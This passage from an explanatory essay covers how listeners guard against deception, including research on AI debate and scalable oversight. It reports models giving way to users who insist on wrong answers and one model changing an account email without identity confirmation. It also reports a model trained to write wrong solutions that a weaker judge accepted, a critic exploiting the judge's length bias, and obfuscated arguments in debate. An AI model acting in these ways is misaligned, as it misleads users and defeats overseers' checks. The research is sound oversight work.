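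Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *Correction or Manipulation?*. They asked seven models questions and then had a simulated user insist on a different answer. Sometimes the user was correcting a wrong answer, and sometimes the user was disputing a right one. The user might simply disagree, claim expertise, repeat the demand or cite a textbook. Because a model that always gives way is only being compliant and one that never does can't be corrected, the researchers measured how much more readily each model gave way when the user was right than when the user was wrong.

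Only the two GPT-6 models in the study did well on this measure, giving way to a wrong user in at most 25% of conversations. Three of Mistral's Ministral models did so in 53% to 81%. Meta's Llama 3.3 gave way in at least 96% of conversations whether the user was right or wrong, so its change of mind was no evidence of who was right.

When the user cited a textbook, five of the seven models gave way more often, and four of them became worse at telling right users from wrong ones. This is surprising because the textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so a model that recognised the real titles could have used them as a clue. Forceful wording made little difference, though the GPT-6 models gave way less often when the user pressed harder.

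The researchers then told three of the models to change an answer only if re-examining the question or a checkable fact supported the change. When the user claimed authority, this instruction cut how often Llama accepted a wrong answer from 97% to 11%, but it also cut how often it accepted a correct one from 99% to 38%. Llama's changes of answer became better evidence that the user was right, with a likelihood ratio of about 3.5. The other two models became no better at telling users who were right from users who were wrong.

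In a second study, the same models acted as customer service agents who were allowed to change an account's email address only after a system message confirmed the user's identity. Five of them, including Llama, never made the change without confirmation, however much the user insisted. The smallest Ministral model made the change without confirmation in 58 of 672 conversations, and in 45 of those the user had claimed to have authority. Llama abandoned correct answers when almost anyone disagreed, but it didn't give in to users when the decision depended on a message they couldn't write.

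## Does hearing from opposing advocates bring out the truth?

A listener who is bad at correcting for one speaker's motives may do better by also hearing from someone who wants the opposite conclusion. Adversarial trials, in which a lawyer for each side finds and presents evidence, rely on this. Any fact that could affect the verdict helps one of the sides, so somebody has a motive to produce it.

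Opposing advocates can bring out the truth even when the listener doesn't think about how each chose what to say. Suppose the coin from the earlier examples lands heads three times in ten. An advocate for heads reports the three heads, and a listener who takes them at face value becomes 89% sure that the coin favours heads. An advocate for tails then reports the seven tails, and the listener's confidence falls to 6%, which is the right answer given all ten flips.

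### When competition protects a naive listener

Milgrom and Roberts worked out when a listener can rely on competition like this. A sophisticated, well-informed listener may not need a second source, because of the unravelling argument. A naive or poorly informed listener does need one, but competition isn't generally enough, though it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

Suppose a judge is about to make a decision that the full facts wouldn't support. If at least one party would prefer the decision that the facts do support, and can prove those facts, that party will speak up. The judge will therefore keep hearing objections until the decision is right. This argument needs the parties to have opposed interests, to have access to the evidence, and to make claims that the judge can verify. (Competition can also work when the judge is trying to do what is best for the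 parties themselves, because a mistake will then hurt at least one of them.)

Advocates who oppose each other may still both want to hide the same fact. In Milgrom's furnace example, the buyer doesn't know that furnaces differ in how often they break down. A rival salesman would tell her if his own model broke down less. But if both models break down every winter, neither salesman will mention it, because she might then repair her old furnace instead of buying from either of them. Milgrom and Roberts find that in settings like this, the buyer needs to be sceptical as well as hear from both sides.

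Unequal resources can also mislead a naive listener. Suppose the coin lands heads five times and tails five times, so the listener should stay at 50%. The advocate for heads has the resources to look at all ten flips and reports the five heads. The advocate for tails can look at only five flips and reports the two tails among them. A listener who just counts the reported flips will be 89% sure that the coin favours heads. A listener who knows that the advocate for heads saw all ten flips and reported every head will realise that the other five were tails.

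### When advocates can lie

If lying has no downside in itself, two advocates who always want opposite decisions can't convey any information. *Competition in Costly Talk* (Vaccari, 2023) studies lies that have a greater downside the further they are from the truth, perhaps because they take more work to fabricate. In its model, both advocates know the truth, but the listener learns it only some of the time.

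Suppose a seller gains £400 if a buyer takes a car, and a rival dealer gains £400 if the buyer doesn't. Either can misstate the car's value, but each pound of misstatement costs them £1. Vaccari finds that when the advocates are evenly matched, the listener follows whoever makes the more extreme claim. If the car is worth £300 more than its price, the rival would have to claim that it is worth over £300 less. That lie would cost more than £600, which is more than the rival could gain, so the seller can tell the truth. But if the car is worth only £100 more than its price, the rival could claim that it is worth £150 less. That lie would cost £250 and would win unless the seller exaggerated the car's value. Each will therefore lie some of the time, and the buyer will sometimes choose wrongly.

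Letting the advocates speak in turn can solve this problem. Vaccari (2022), in *Efficient Communication in Organizations*, proves that having opponents speak publicly, one after the other, can lead both to tell the truth. Suppose the seller goes first and says the car is worth £100 more than its price. The buyer can decide to believe the rival only if the rival then claims the car is worth over £300 less than its price. If the seller is telling the truth, that lie would cost the rival more than £400, and the rival would lose money by telling it. If the car is really worth £50 less than its price, the rival can afford to make the claim, for a little over £250. The seller's lie would then fail, so the seller has no reason to tell it.

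Hearing from opposing advocates brings out the truth only if the buyer knows what each side stands to gain and what it would lose by lying. The hearing also has to be public, because advocates who speak to the buyer separately could agree on a story beforehand. Advocates who want the same decision can coordinate even in public.

### When there are more than two answers

Sometimes nobody is arguing for the right answer. Suppose a car pulls to the left, and the tyres, the suspension and a bent chassis are equally likely causes. A tyre dealer blames the tyres and a suspension specialist blames the suspension. Neither has a reason to mention the chassis, because neither would get the work of repairing it. If the specialist proves that the tyres are fine, an owner who assumes that one of the two must be right will be certain that the suspension is the cause, when the probability is only 50%.

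Advocates may reveal more if they choose tests whose results they can't hide. The prosecutor in the earlier example got 60 defendants convicted by making the judge exactly 50% sure that each was guilty, just enough to convict. Suppose the defence can order a test too, and picks one that proves guilt for one guilty defendant in thirty and otherwise shows nothing. On average, this proves that one of the 60 is guilty. Of the other 59, 29 are guilty, so the judge is only 49% sure that each is guilty and acquits them all.

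A prosecutor who expects this will choose a more accurate investigation. Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that the two sides end up revealing the truth when one side's gain is always the other's loss and there are only two possible answers. With more than two, the judge typically still learns enough to make the best decision, but is certain to learn which answer is true only if each answer calls for a different decision. The tyre dealer and the specialist don't fit this model, because they both lose if the chassis is bent. The result also requires the advocates to have a wide choice of tests. If they have very few, competition can leave the judge knowing less.

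### Experiments on legal procedure

In an inquisitorial system, the court leads the investigation, and the purest form has no partisan lawyers. In the 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker began running experiments to compare it with the adversarial system. Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, asked 104 law students to investigate a stabbing that might have been self-defence. They spent points to buy facts, then chose which to pass on to the judge. Half stood to earn more if their client won, and the experimenters told the rest to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision.

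The partisan students searched harder only when most of the facts were unfavourable to their side. When a quarter of the facts were favourable, they bought about 26 facts on average, compared with about 20 for the neutral students. When half or three-quarters were favourable, the two groups did not differ significantly. The partisans passed on almost no unfavourable facts, while the neutral students passed on nearly the same mix as they had found.

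Extra effort by the weaker side can make a case look closer than it is. Partisans with a weak case and a partisan opponent bought 27.5 facts on average, while those with a strong case bought 17. If each side reported all of its favourable facts and no others, the judge would hear about seven facts for the weaker side and thirteen for the stronger. The weaker side would then account for 35% of the evidence presented, although only 25% of the facts favoured it. Two neutral investigators would have given the judge a more accurate picture.

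Adversarial presentation did better in another of Thibaut and Walker's experiments, which Diamond and Zeisel describe in a 1977 review of their book *Procedural Justice*. The experimenters first prejudiced some participants by reading them similar cases in which the action was mostly unlawful. Everyone then heard 25 facts for each side, either from a single presenter or from one presenter per side. The prejudice had less effect on the people who heard two presenters. But even with two presenters, whichever side went last had more influence.

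Diamond and Zeisel doubt that these results show which system is better in practice. They call some of the inquisitorial procedures in the experiments "only parodies of the real world". European courts also have opposing lawyers, and the main difference is that the judge asks most of the questions. The participants were students, and each investigator had only one case. An overworked public defender who finds unfavorable facts might seek a plea bargain and spend the time on a more promising client. If so, the extra effort the experiment found on the weaker side may not occur where it matters most.

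Later work hasn't settled the question. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025) argues that playing a partisan role distorts how legal actors interpret evidence, so some of what an advocate says may be sincere but slanted. *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, a theoretical study of parties who can falsify evidence at a cost, finds that each procedure is better under some conditions. In its model, the two parties never both testify, and neither testifies when the evidence is close to what people expected.

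### Debate between AI systems

AI researchers face a similar problem when a system knows more than the people judging its answers. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two systems to argue with each other in front of a human judge. Each system gives an answer, the two take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

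One of their examples, with figures added, shows why this might be true. Suppose a system gives a total for the prime numbers below a million. The judge can't count them, but can ask for separate totals for the upper and lower halves of the range. If the overall total is wrong, at least one of these must be wrong, and the opponent identifies a wrong one. They then split that half the same way. After about 20 splits they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

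Irving and colleagues had two debaters choose which six pixels of a handwritten digit to show to a weak image classifier, which raised its accuracy from 59% to 89%. The debaters couldn't fake pixels, and Irving and colleagues recognise that this matters, because a debate about how a coin landed is useless if the judge never gets to see the coin.

Some false arguments are hard to refute even for an opponent who knows they are false. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater hides an error so well that the opponent can only guess where it is. Splitting the argument into parts doesn't help if the opponent can't tell which part is wrong.

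### How much debate helps

Researchers usually compare debate with hearing from a single adviser, who argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. In most of these studies, the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked judges about stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked the quotations that were genuine. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19, half of them with mainstream views and half sceptical. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. The table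 shows how often judges chose the right answer before and after getting help. (For Khan and colleagues, the "before" figures come from judges who had no help.)

| Judges | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, Khan and colleagues | 48% → 54% | 48% → 76% |
| People, Khan and colleagues | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| People, Rahman and colleagues | 61% → 60% | 63% → 70% |
| People, Carro and colleagues | 51% → 49% | 41% → 58% |
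| Claude Sonnet 4, Carro and colleagues | 84% → 77% | 85% → 79% |

In all three studies, people were about ten percentage points more accurate after a debate than after hearing from one adviser. In the COVID-19 study, the advantage was 15 points for people with mainstream views. For sceptics it was about 5 points, which could easily be due to chance.

The 16-point rise for people in Carro and colleagues' study probably overstates the benefit. These people started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some improvement was likely anyway. Another group, who read the same kind of debate before discussing it together, rose from 52% to 63%, but this wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The discussion itself didn't make them more accurate.

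A single adviser who is wrong half the time is also a weak baseline for debate. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that when people weren't confident in their own answers, AI systems persuaded them of falsehoods as easily as truths. A fairer test is whether judges do better with a debate than by answering alone.

On that test, debate often doesn't help. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that debate beat a single adviser on all nine tasks they tested. But it clearly beat the judge answering alone only when the debaters had read an article that the judge hadn't. On tasks such as mathematics and logic, where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate gave little or no advantage.

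This fits Milgrom and Roberts's conditions. In Khan and colleagues' task, the debaters were strictly opposed, both could read the story, the judge could trust the verified quotations, and there were only two answers. Debate brought out facts that the judge lacked. With a difficult proof, the judge can see every line but may not be able to tell which one is wrong. An opponent who points to an error helps only if the judge can then check it.

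*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found much the same on programming and logic problems. One model proposed a solution, another agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The adviser in their comparison defended its own solution, so it didn't have to argue for something it thought was false. Adding a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. It made no difference for the other two.

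The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked its objections. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken, relying on the critic's word instead. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. These conditions are still a hypothesis because only five pairs were tested. Carro and colleagues also found mixed results for AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's, though not by a statistically significant amount.

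The original proposal was to use debate in training, where a system has many chances to learn what fools the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems, rewarding it when a weaker model accepted its solutions. With no critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. They then trained the model to criticise solutions as well, rewarding it in that role when the judge rejected a solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

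The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for length. In early runs it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time. The researchers fixed this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, which also left the critic less room to explain real errors. A judge's bias can therefore give one side an advantage even when both have the same abilities and information.

### Agreeing on a test in advance

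Advocates usually choose their evidence after seeing what it shows. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test together and say before running it what each result would mean. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted this as a way for researchers to settle disputes, often with a neutral colleague as referee.

A buyer and seller could similarly agree to have an independent mechanic test the gearbox, and to lower the price by £500 if it fails. Neither can then leave out an unwelcome result or decide afterwards that the test didn't matter. Unlike double crux, this doesn't require the seller to be sincere about what would change their mind, as long as they have to keep to the agreement.

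But the method still requires whoever chooses the test to be honest about what they know. Suppose 80% of such gearboxes are sound, and the usual test passes 95% of sound ones and 20% of faulty ones. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 4.75, so it should raise the buyer's confidence that the gearbox is sound from 80% to 95%. But suppose the seller knows that the gearbox slips only when hot, and suggests testing it cold. If sellers of faulty gearboxes always choose a test that their gearboxes pass as often as sound ones do, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the buyer should stay at 80%. The buyer can avoid this by letting the mechanic choose the test, but still relies on the seller not to tamper with the car first and on the mechanic to report the result truthfully.

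## What can a single reasoner do against possible deception, and at what cost?

A listener facing one doubtful source often has no opposing advocate to hear and no test that both sides have agreed on. The listener can still argue, refuse to be persuaded, check elsewhere or prepare in advance. Each defence means giving up some assumption of cooperative inference. If the source was honest, the listener also loses something by using it, such as time, goodwill or true information that they reject.

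### How sure is sure enough?

How much protection a listener needs depends on the stakes. Suppose acting on a claim gains you £100 if it is true and loses you £900 if it is false. If *p* is the probability that it is true, your average gain from acting is

100*p* − 900(1 − *p*) = 1,000*p* − 900

This is positive only when *p* is above 0.9. In general, acting is worthwhile only when *p* is above the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. If you stood to gain £900 and lose £100, the threshold would be 0.1, and it could make sense to act on a claim you thought was probably false. Two buyers who trust a seller equally can therefore be right to act differently if their stakes differ.

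You can use the same figures to work out the value of a check that would tell you for certain whether the claim is true. If you are 95% sure of the claim, then without the check you would act and lose £900 one time in twenty, so the check saves you £45 on average. At 99% it saves you £9. At 50% you would do nothing without the check and miss a gain of £100 half the time, so it is worth £50. The check is worth most, £90, when you are exactly at the threshold.

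### The claim or the motive?

In *Assume Bad Faith*, Davis drops the assumption that people's stated reasons are their real ones. He thinks hidden motives are so common that refusing to talk to anyone who has them would leave us with nobody to talk to. He suggests two ways to carry on a discussion. One is to stick to the object level, judging each argument on its merits and treating the speaker's motives as off-topic. The other, which he calls "full-contact psychoanalysis", is to let both people question each other's motives as well.

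He illustrates the second with a factory owner who wants to build on wetlands and a campaigner who wants to stop it. The regulator can block the plan only to protect birds, so the two argue about whether a gas from the factory makes birds sad, though neither cares about this. If someone points out what each wants, they can bargain over the wetlands and stop distorting what everyone else believes about the gas.

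Questioning motives is hard to do well, so Davis recommends discussing the claims themselves by default and raising motives only as a last resort against stonewalling. Suppose you point out that a seller has contradicted himself, and he changes the subject. You can first say that you don't see how the new subject resolves the contradiction. If that fails, you can say you think he is trying to avoid being pinned down. He can answer that charge by giving another reason for changing the subject, whereas a general accusation of bad faith gives him nothing specific to answer.

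Sticking to the object level works best when both people can examine the evidence, as with a calculation, and is less useful when the listener has only the speaker's word. In another of Davis's examples, you think a concert is on Thursday, but a friend who has just checked the website says it is on Friday, and you believe them at once. If you ignored everything about your friend, you would have to look up the date yourself.

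A deceiver can also adapt to an object-level discussion by selectively presenting evidence. So a listener can leave a speaker's motives out of the conversation, but should still consider them when deciding what to believe.

Commenters on the essay thought it missed the purpose of assuming good faith. People in a conflict tend to make too much of each other's mistakes, and each accusation provokes another. One commenter argued that you can interrupt this cycle without believing anything false by remembering that you may have misread the other person or their motives. Sabien similarly argues that distrust can be self-fulfilling. Davis's default reduces the risk because most discussions never reach the subject of motives. But he gives no evidence of how often people guess motives correctly during an argument, and an honest person may be unable to disprove a wrong guess.

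### Refusing to be persuaded

You can judge arguments on their merits only if you can tell good ones from bad ones. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger Scott Alexander says he found he couldn't do this in ancient history. When he was young, he read *Ages in Chaos* by Immanuel Velikovsky, a writer of pseudohistory, and thought it was obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously correct, and then the replies to the rebuttals, which convinced him again.

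Alexander escaped by reading other fringe authors. Their theories all seemed practically proven too, but they contradicted each other. For example, one traced the story of Noah's Flood to the loss of Atlantis, and another to a shift in the Earth's orbit. Alexander learned from this how unreliable his own judgement of such theories was. If ten mutually incompatible theories each convince you, your conviction is wrong at least nine times out of ten.

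Alexander decided to accept what professors of archaeology believe and to ignore arguments against it, however good they sound. He calls this epistemic learned helplessness and says Bayes' rule requires it. If a false argument would sound as convincing as a true one, hearing a convincing argument has a likelihood ratio of 1.

The ratio will rarely be exactly 1. Suppose a skilled advocate could convince you of a true claim 90% of the time and of a false one 60% of the time, which gives a ratio of 1.5. If you thought a theory had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true, a convincing argument should raise that to about 0.15%, so you lose almost nothing by ignoring it. If you started at 30%, the argument should raise that to 39%, and ignoring it wastes evidence. You therefore lose least by refusing to listen to arguments for strange claims in subjects you know little about. Those are roughly the cases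 in which Alexander refuses, and he trusts his own reasoning in most others.

Alexander thinks most people should refuse to be persuaded more often than he does, because a clever politician or dishonest businessman could argue them into anything. They protect themselves by never letting anyone convince them of something that sounds weird. The main objection is that some true conclusions sound weird. Alexander agrees, and points out that in some circles it sounds weird to say that astrology doesn't work. He also thinks that only people who never learned this habit can discover that a basic belief is wrong and get others to consider it.

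The defence also depends on what you fall back on. A law student who had studied the history of compulsory sterilisation in the United States commented on the essay that almost everyone involved had very convincing legal and scientific arguments for it. Only Justice Pierce Butler dissented when the Supreme Court upheld it in *Buck v. Bell*. At the time, distrusting clever arguments and deferring to respected experts would have led to opposite conclusions.

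A deceiver who meets a listener like this can stop arguing and make the claim sound ordinary, or attribute it to an expert. The responsible doctors in Alexander's other example are harder to exploit. They ignore exciting new studies until other researchers have repeated them and an institution has reviewed the results. When the first study was right, patients wait longer to benefit from it, but the doctors eventually change their minds.

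### Lies that a source won't risk

The experts or newspapers that a listener falls back on may be biased too. In *Bounded Distrust*, Alexander argues that you can still learn a lot from a biased source if you know which kinds of falsehood it won't risk. He is a liberal who doesn't trust Fox News, but he would believe it if it showed live footage of a mass shooting at Yankee Stadium, or of the police naming a suspect. Faking either would go far beyond anything he has heard of Fox doing and would cause a huge scandal.

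Alexander thinks conservatives can reason the same way about the *Washington Post*. It ran an article suggesting that Abraham Lincoln was friends with Karl Marx, which he found badly misleading even though most of its statements were literally true. The article said that Marx had written to Lincoln, for example, but left out that presidents get thousands of letters and that there is no evidence Lincoln read Marx's. A few people pointed out the problems, and hardly anyone noticed. When the *Post* reported that the 2020 election wasn't rigged, every major institution was looking into the question, so a false report would have been much riskier.

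Suppose a lie would gain a car seller £400, but the seller would have to pay £2,000 if the buyer proved it. The lie is worth telling only if the chance of the buyer proving it is below 20%. A buyer can therefore put more weight on "it passed its inspection in March", which anyone can look up, than on "I never drove it hard." The same principle applies in Vaccari's models, where lying beyond a certain point loses the liar more than it gains. This reasoning fails when the seller has nothing to lose, perhaps because they gave a false name and address.

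These limits don't prevent the most harmful falsehoods. Alexander assumes that Fox, like other media, helped spread the story that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, which he thinks did more damage than an invented shooting would have. If you know the limits, you can tell which individual statements to accept, but the overall impression may still be false. When the source is honest, you lose less this way than by distrusting it completely, because you accept its plain statements and miss only what it meant to imply.

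The skill is also hard to learn. Alexander describes a Soviet government that announces a "good" harvest when it expects famine and a "glorious" one when the harvest really is good. People who know the code prepare correctly, while those who don't are unprepared for famine year after year and then disbelieve the announcement that is true. Alexander doesn't blame them, and thinks people without the skill may be safer distrusting everything than believing everything.

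A reply, *On Bounded Distrust*, accepts Alexander's central idea but calls the skill "often anti-inductive", meaning a pattern tends to stop working once people rely on it. For example, if everyone believes live footage, fake footage becomes more valuable. Alexander's evidence is mostly his own reading of particular cases, and he admits that his confidence in it could be misplaced. He and Alexandros Marinos came to opposite conclusions about ivermectin as a Covid treatment, even though they agreed that a mechanical analysis of the studies favoured it, that experts thought it didn't work, and that experts are sometimes biased.

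### Does anyone else confirm it?

A listener who doesn't want to rely on a source at all can ask someone else. How much this helps depends on whether the second source found out independently. Suppose two sources are each right 80% of the time, and you start at even odds. One report that a claim is true has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4. If both say it is true and they are independent, the ratio is 4 × 4 = 16, and the probability is 16/17, or 0.94. If the second copied the first, its report adds nothing, and the probability stays at 0.80. If you think there is an even chance that it copied, the ratio is

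(½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.64) ÷ (½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.04) = 6

This gives a probability of 0.86.

A reasoner who checks one source against another can still be fooled if the deceiver supplies both. In 1944, German intelligence had what looked like many agents in Britain, whose reports pointed to an Allied landing near Calais. The British were controlling the agents, and one of them, Juan Pujol, had invented a whole network of informants. Agreement among the reports therefore gave the Germans no more evidence than a single report would have.

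Searching online to check a news story can also make people more likely to believe a false one. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, asked Americans to judge popular articles, usually within two or three days of publication, and compared their answers with those of professional fact-checkers. In the first experiment, people encouraged to search online were 5.7 percentage points more likely to call a false or misleading article true. In the second, people judged an article before and after searching. Of those who had correctly called it false, 17.6% changed their answer to true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed theirs to false.

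The effect was about the same size months after publication, and for articles about Covid-19. In a fifth experiment, the researchers recorded people's search results and found the effect mainly among people who got low-quality results. They blame data voids, topics on which a search engine has little reliable material. Unreliable outlets often reuse each other's stories and repeat distinctive phrases, so someone who searches for those phrases finds several copies of the story and takes them for independent reports that confirm it.

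A reader can guard against deception by lateral reading, which means checking the source before the claim. The reader leaves a page soon after arriving and looks up what others say about whoever runs it. *It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* (Andrews, 2022) describes how Stanford researchers learned the method from professional fact-checkers, who were much harder to fool than historians or students. For example, one organisation's website calls it a non-profit that works to improve health, but a few seconds of searching elsewhere shows that giant food companies fund it.

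The Stanford researchers had teachers give about half of 500 high school students six lessons in the method. Those students did twice as well afterwards at spotting dubious websites, but still earned only half the available points. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021) describes the study as a matched comparison of classrooms, not a randomised experiment as Andrews calls it, so some of the gain could come from other differences between the classes.

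Other studies suggest that teaching people to assess sources helps, but not reliably. *Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) pooled 64 controlled studies of such teaching. The average effect was 0.42 standard deviations, enough to put a typical trained person ahead of about 66% of untrained people. Lateral reading had the largest effects. But the results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a small harm to a large benefit.

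The benefit may also fade. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* reports a randomised trial with 2,666 adults in Germany. Some learned to check the outlet and others to search for the claim. Both groups improved slightly, but two weeks later they were no longer clearly better than a control group. Nygren and Efimova (2025), in *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education*, found that a fact-checking workshop in a Swedish school had no significant effect on students' judgements after three months, and the students didn't report using digital tools to check things more often.

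The German trial found no sign that teaching people to search made their judgement worse, unlike the experiments by Aslett and colleagues. It taught people a search strategy, while the American participants mostly searched as they liked, so the way people search may matter, though the countries and articles also differed.

Deceivers can adapt to lateral reading by setting up other sites that praise their original one. The method also disadvantages honest newcomers, because nobody has written about them yet.

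### Spot checks and track records

Checking everything a source says removes the need to trust it, but also most of the benefit of using it. In *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, Kubsch (2026) argues that people who accept whatever an AI system tells them adopt its errors, while people who check everything repeat the work it was meant to save. He recommends scrutinizing each claim in proportion to how unreliable it is likely to be.

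A spot check can show how unreliable a source is. Kubsch cites a study of research proposals that an advanced AI model drafted without drawing on the literature. In those proposals, 44.5% of the references were made up. If the fake references were spread evenly, looking up any three would turn up at least one fake 83% of the time.

Spot checks are less effective against someone who lies rarely. Suppose a car seller makes ten checkable claims, two of them false. If you check three at random, you have a 53% chance of finding a lie. If you initially thought the seller was equally likely to be completely honest or to be telling two lies, finding that all three claims are true should raise your confidence in the seller's honesty from 50% to only 68%.

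You also have to choose which claims to check. A seller who says "ring the garage" has picked a claim they expect to pass. You learn more about a seller's honesty from a check if they don't know in advance what you can verify, as in the strategic use of evidence. Random checks help you judge the seller's overall honesty, but most liars lie about what affects the price, so it makes sense to check those claims first.

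A track record lets you judge a source by claims that have already proved true or false, but a patient deceiver can build a good one by being honest about small things. Suppose a garage has given you fifty accurate tyre-pressure readings. A garage that lies only to sell expensive repairs would have the same record, so the readings are evidence that its gauge works, but not that it won't cheat you.

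A listener judging a source's honesty should give more weight to occasions when the source would have gained by lying. Suppose an honest garage always tells customers when they don't need a costly repair, while a greedy one does so one time in five. If the garage told two customers they didn't need the repair, the likelihood ratio is 25 in favour of its being honest. This ratio holds only if you found the customers yourself, since the garage would introduce you only to satisfied ones.

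### Treating deception as a hypothesis

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, devised analysis of competing hypotheses for intelligence analysts, whose opponents work hard to fool them. Analysts list every plausible explanation of what they have seen, including that someone is deceiving them, and ask how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation. Evidence that fits all the explanations equally well doesn't help them choose, however striking it is.

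The table applies this to a car, with invented figures. At first, the buyer thinks there is an 80% chance that the gearbox is sound, a 10% chance that it has a fault the seller doesn't know about, and a 10% chance that the seller is hiding a fault. A warm engine may matter because some faults show up only when a car starts from cold.

| What the buyer observes | Chance if the gearbox is sound | Chance if the seller doesn't know of the fault | Chance if the seller is hiding a fault |
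|---|---|---|---|
| The seller says "the gearbox is fine" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The engine is already warm when the buyer arrives | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| The seller refuses to let the buyer's mechanic see the car | 5% | 5% | 50% |

The seller's words leave the probability that the seller is hiding a fault at 10%. The warm engine raises it to 25%, and the refusal raises it to 77%. A buyer who considered only whether the seller was right or mistaken would have seen nothing unusual in the warm engine or the refusal, because both explanations predict them equally well.

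Writing down the probabilities in advance also keeps suspicion open to disproof, which addresses Sabien's worry about cynicism. If a refusal makes deception more likely, agreeing must make it less likely. In this example, if the seller agreed to the inspection after the buyer had noticed the warm engine, the buyer's probability of a hidden fault would fall from 25% to 15%.

A deceiver who knows what the buyer is looking for can leave the engine cold and agree to an inspection by a friendly mechanic. The method also makes some honest people look guilty. In this example, one honest seller in twenty refuses the inspection, perhaps because too many buyers have wasted their time. If such a seller's engine also happened to be warm, the buyer would be 77% sure that the seller was lying.

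### Learning the tricks in advance

Inoculation, also called prebunking, tries to prepare people before they meet a doubtful claim, whereas the defences described so far start afterwards. It warns people that someone may try to manipulate them and shows them weakened examples of the techniques, explaining what is wrong with each. The idea comes from the psychologist William McGuire, who compared it to vaccination. Modern versions include short videos and games such as *Bad News*, in which players learn the techniques by using them to win followers.

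In *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) tested three videos on 19,735 people aged 45 and over. Each explained one manipulation technique: blaming a group for a complex problem, taking information out of context, or discrediting opponents with personal attacks. A control group watched highlights of the footballer Lionel Messi. People who had seen a relevant video were better at telling manipulative posts from ordinary ones, but the effects were small (about 0.08 to 0.38 standard deviations).

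It is harder to establish whether inoculation improves people's judgement or only makes them more suspicious. Someone who starts calling every story false will catch more false ones, even if they can't tell true from false any better than before. Researchers therefore separate this ability, called discrimination, from response bias, a general tendency towards one answer. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five earlier studies of *Bad News* and a similar game in this way. When the true and false stories were comparable, players called more of both false but didn't get better at telling them apart.

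Larger analyses have since reached opposite conclusions. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, combined 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that inoculation improved discrimination without increasing general suspicion. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* combined 30 experiments with 30,530 people and found that prebunking increased suspicion, but found no improvement in discrimination. An earlier review of 42 studies, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, found that inoculated people believed false information less and real information slightly more. General suspicion can't explain that result, because it would have lowered belief in both.

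Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, notes that all 33 experiments in the favourable analysis came from the same extended research group. If they share a flaw, such as false stories that are too easy to recognise, the number of experiments doesn't correct it, as with the two sources that copy each other. Stafford has no evidence of such a flaw, and the analysis moved him towards thinking that inoculation works.

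Other methods raise the same worry. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, ran experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation reduced false beliefs but also made people more sceptical of accurate information. A statement from the American Psychological Association, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, suggests that some of this scepticism may come from how such studies are designed.

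On this evidence, inoculation probably helps a little with the techniques it covers, but the benefit can't be relied on to last. In the Swedish school, Nygren and Efimova found that playing *Bad News* had no significant effect three months later. A deceiver can also switch to a technique that the training didn't cover, or mislead through a careful choice of facts without saying anything manipulative.

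### When suspicion costs more than it saves

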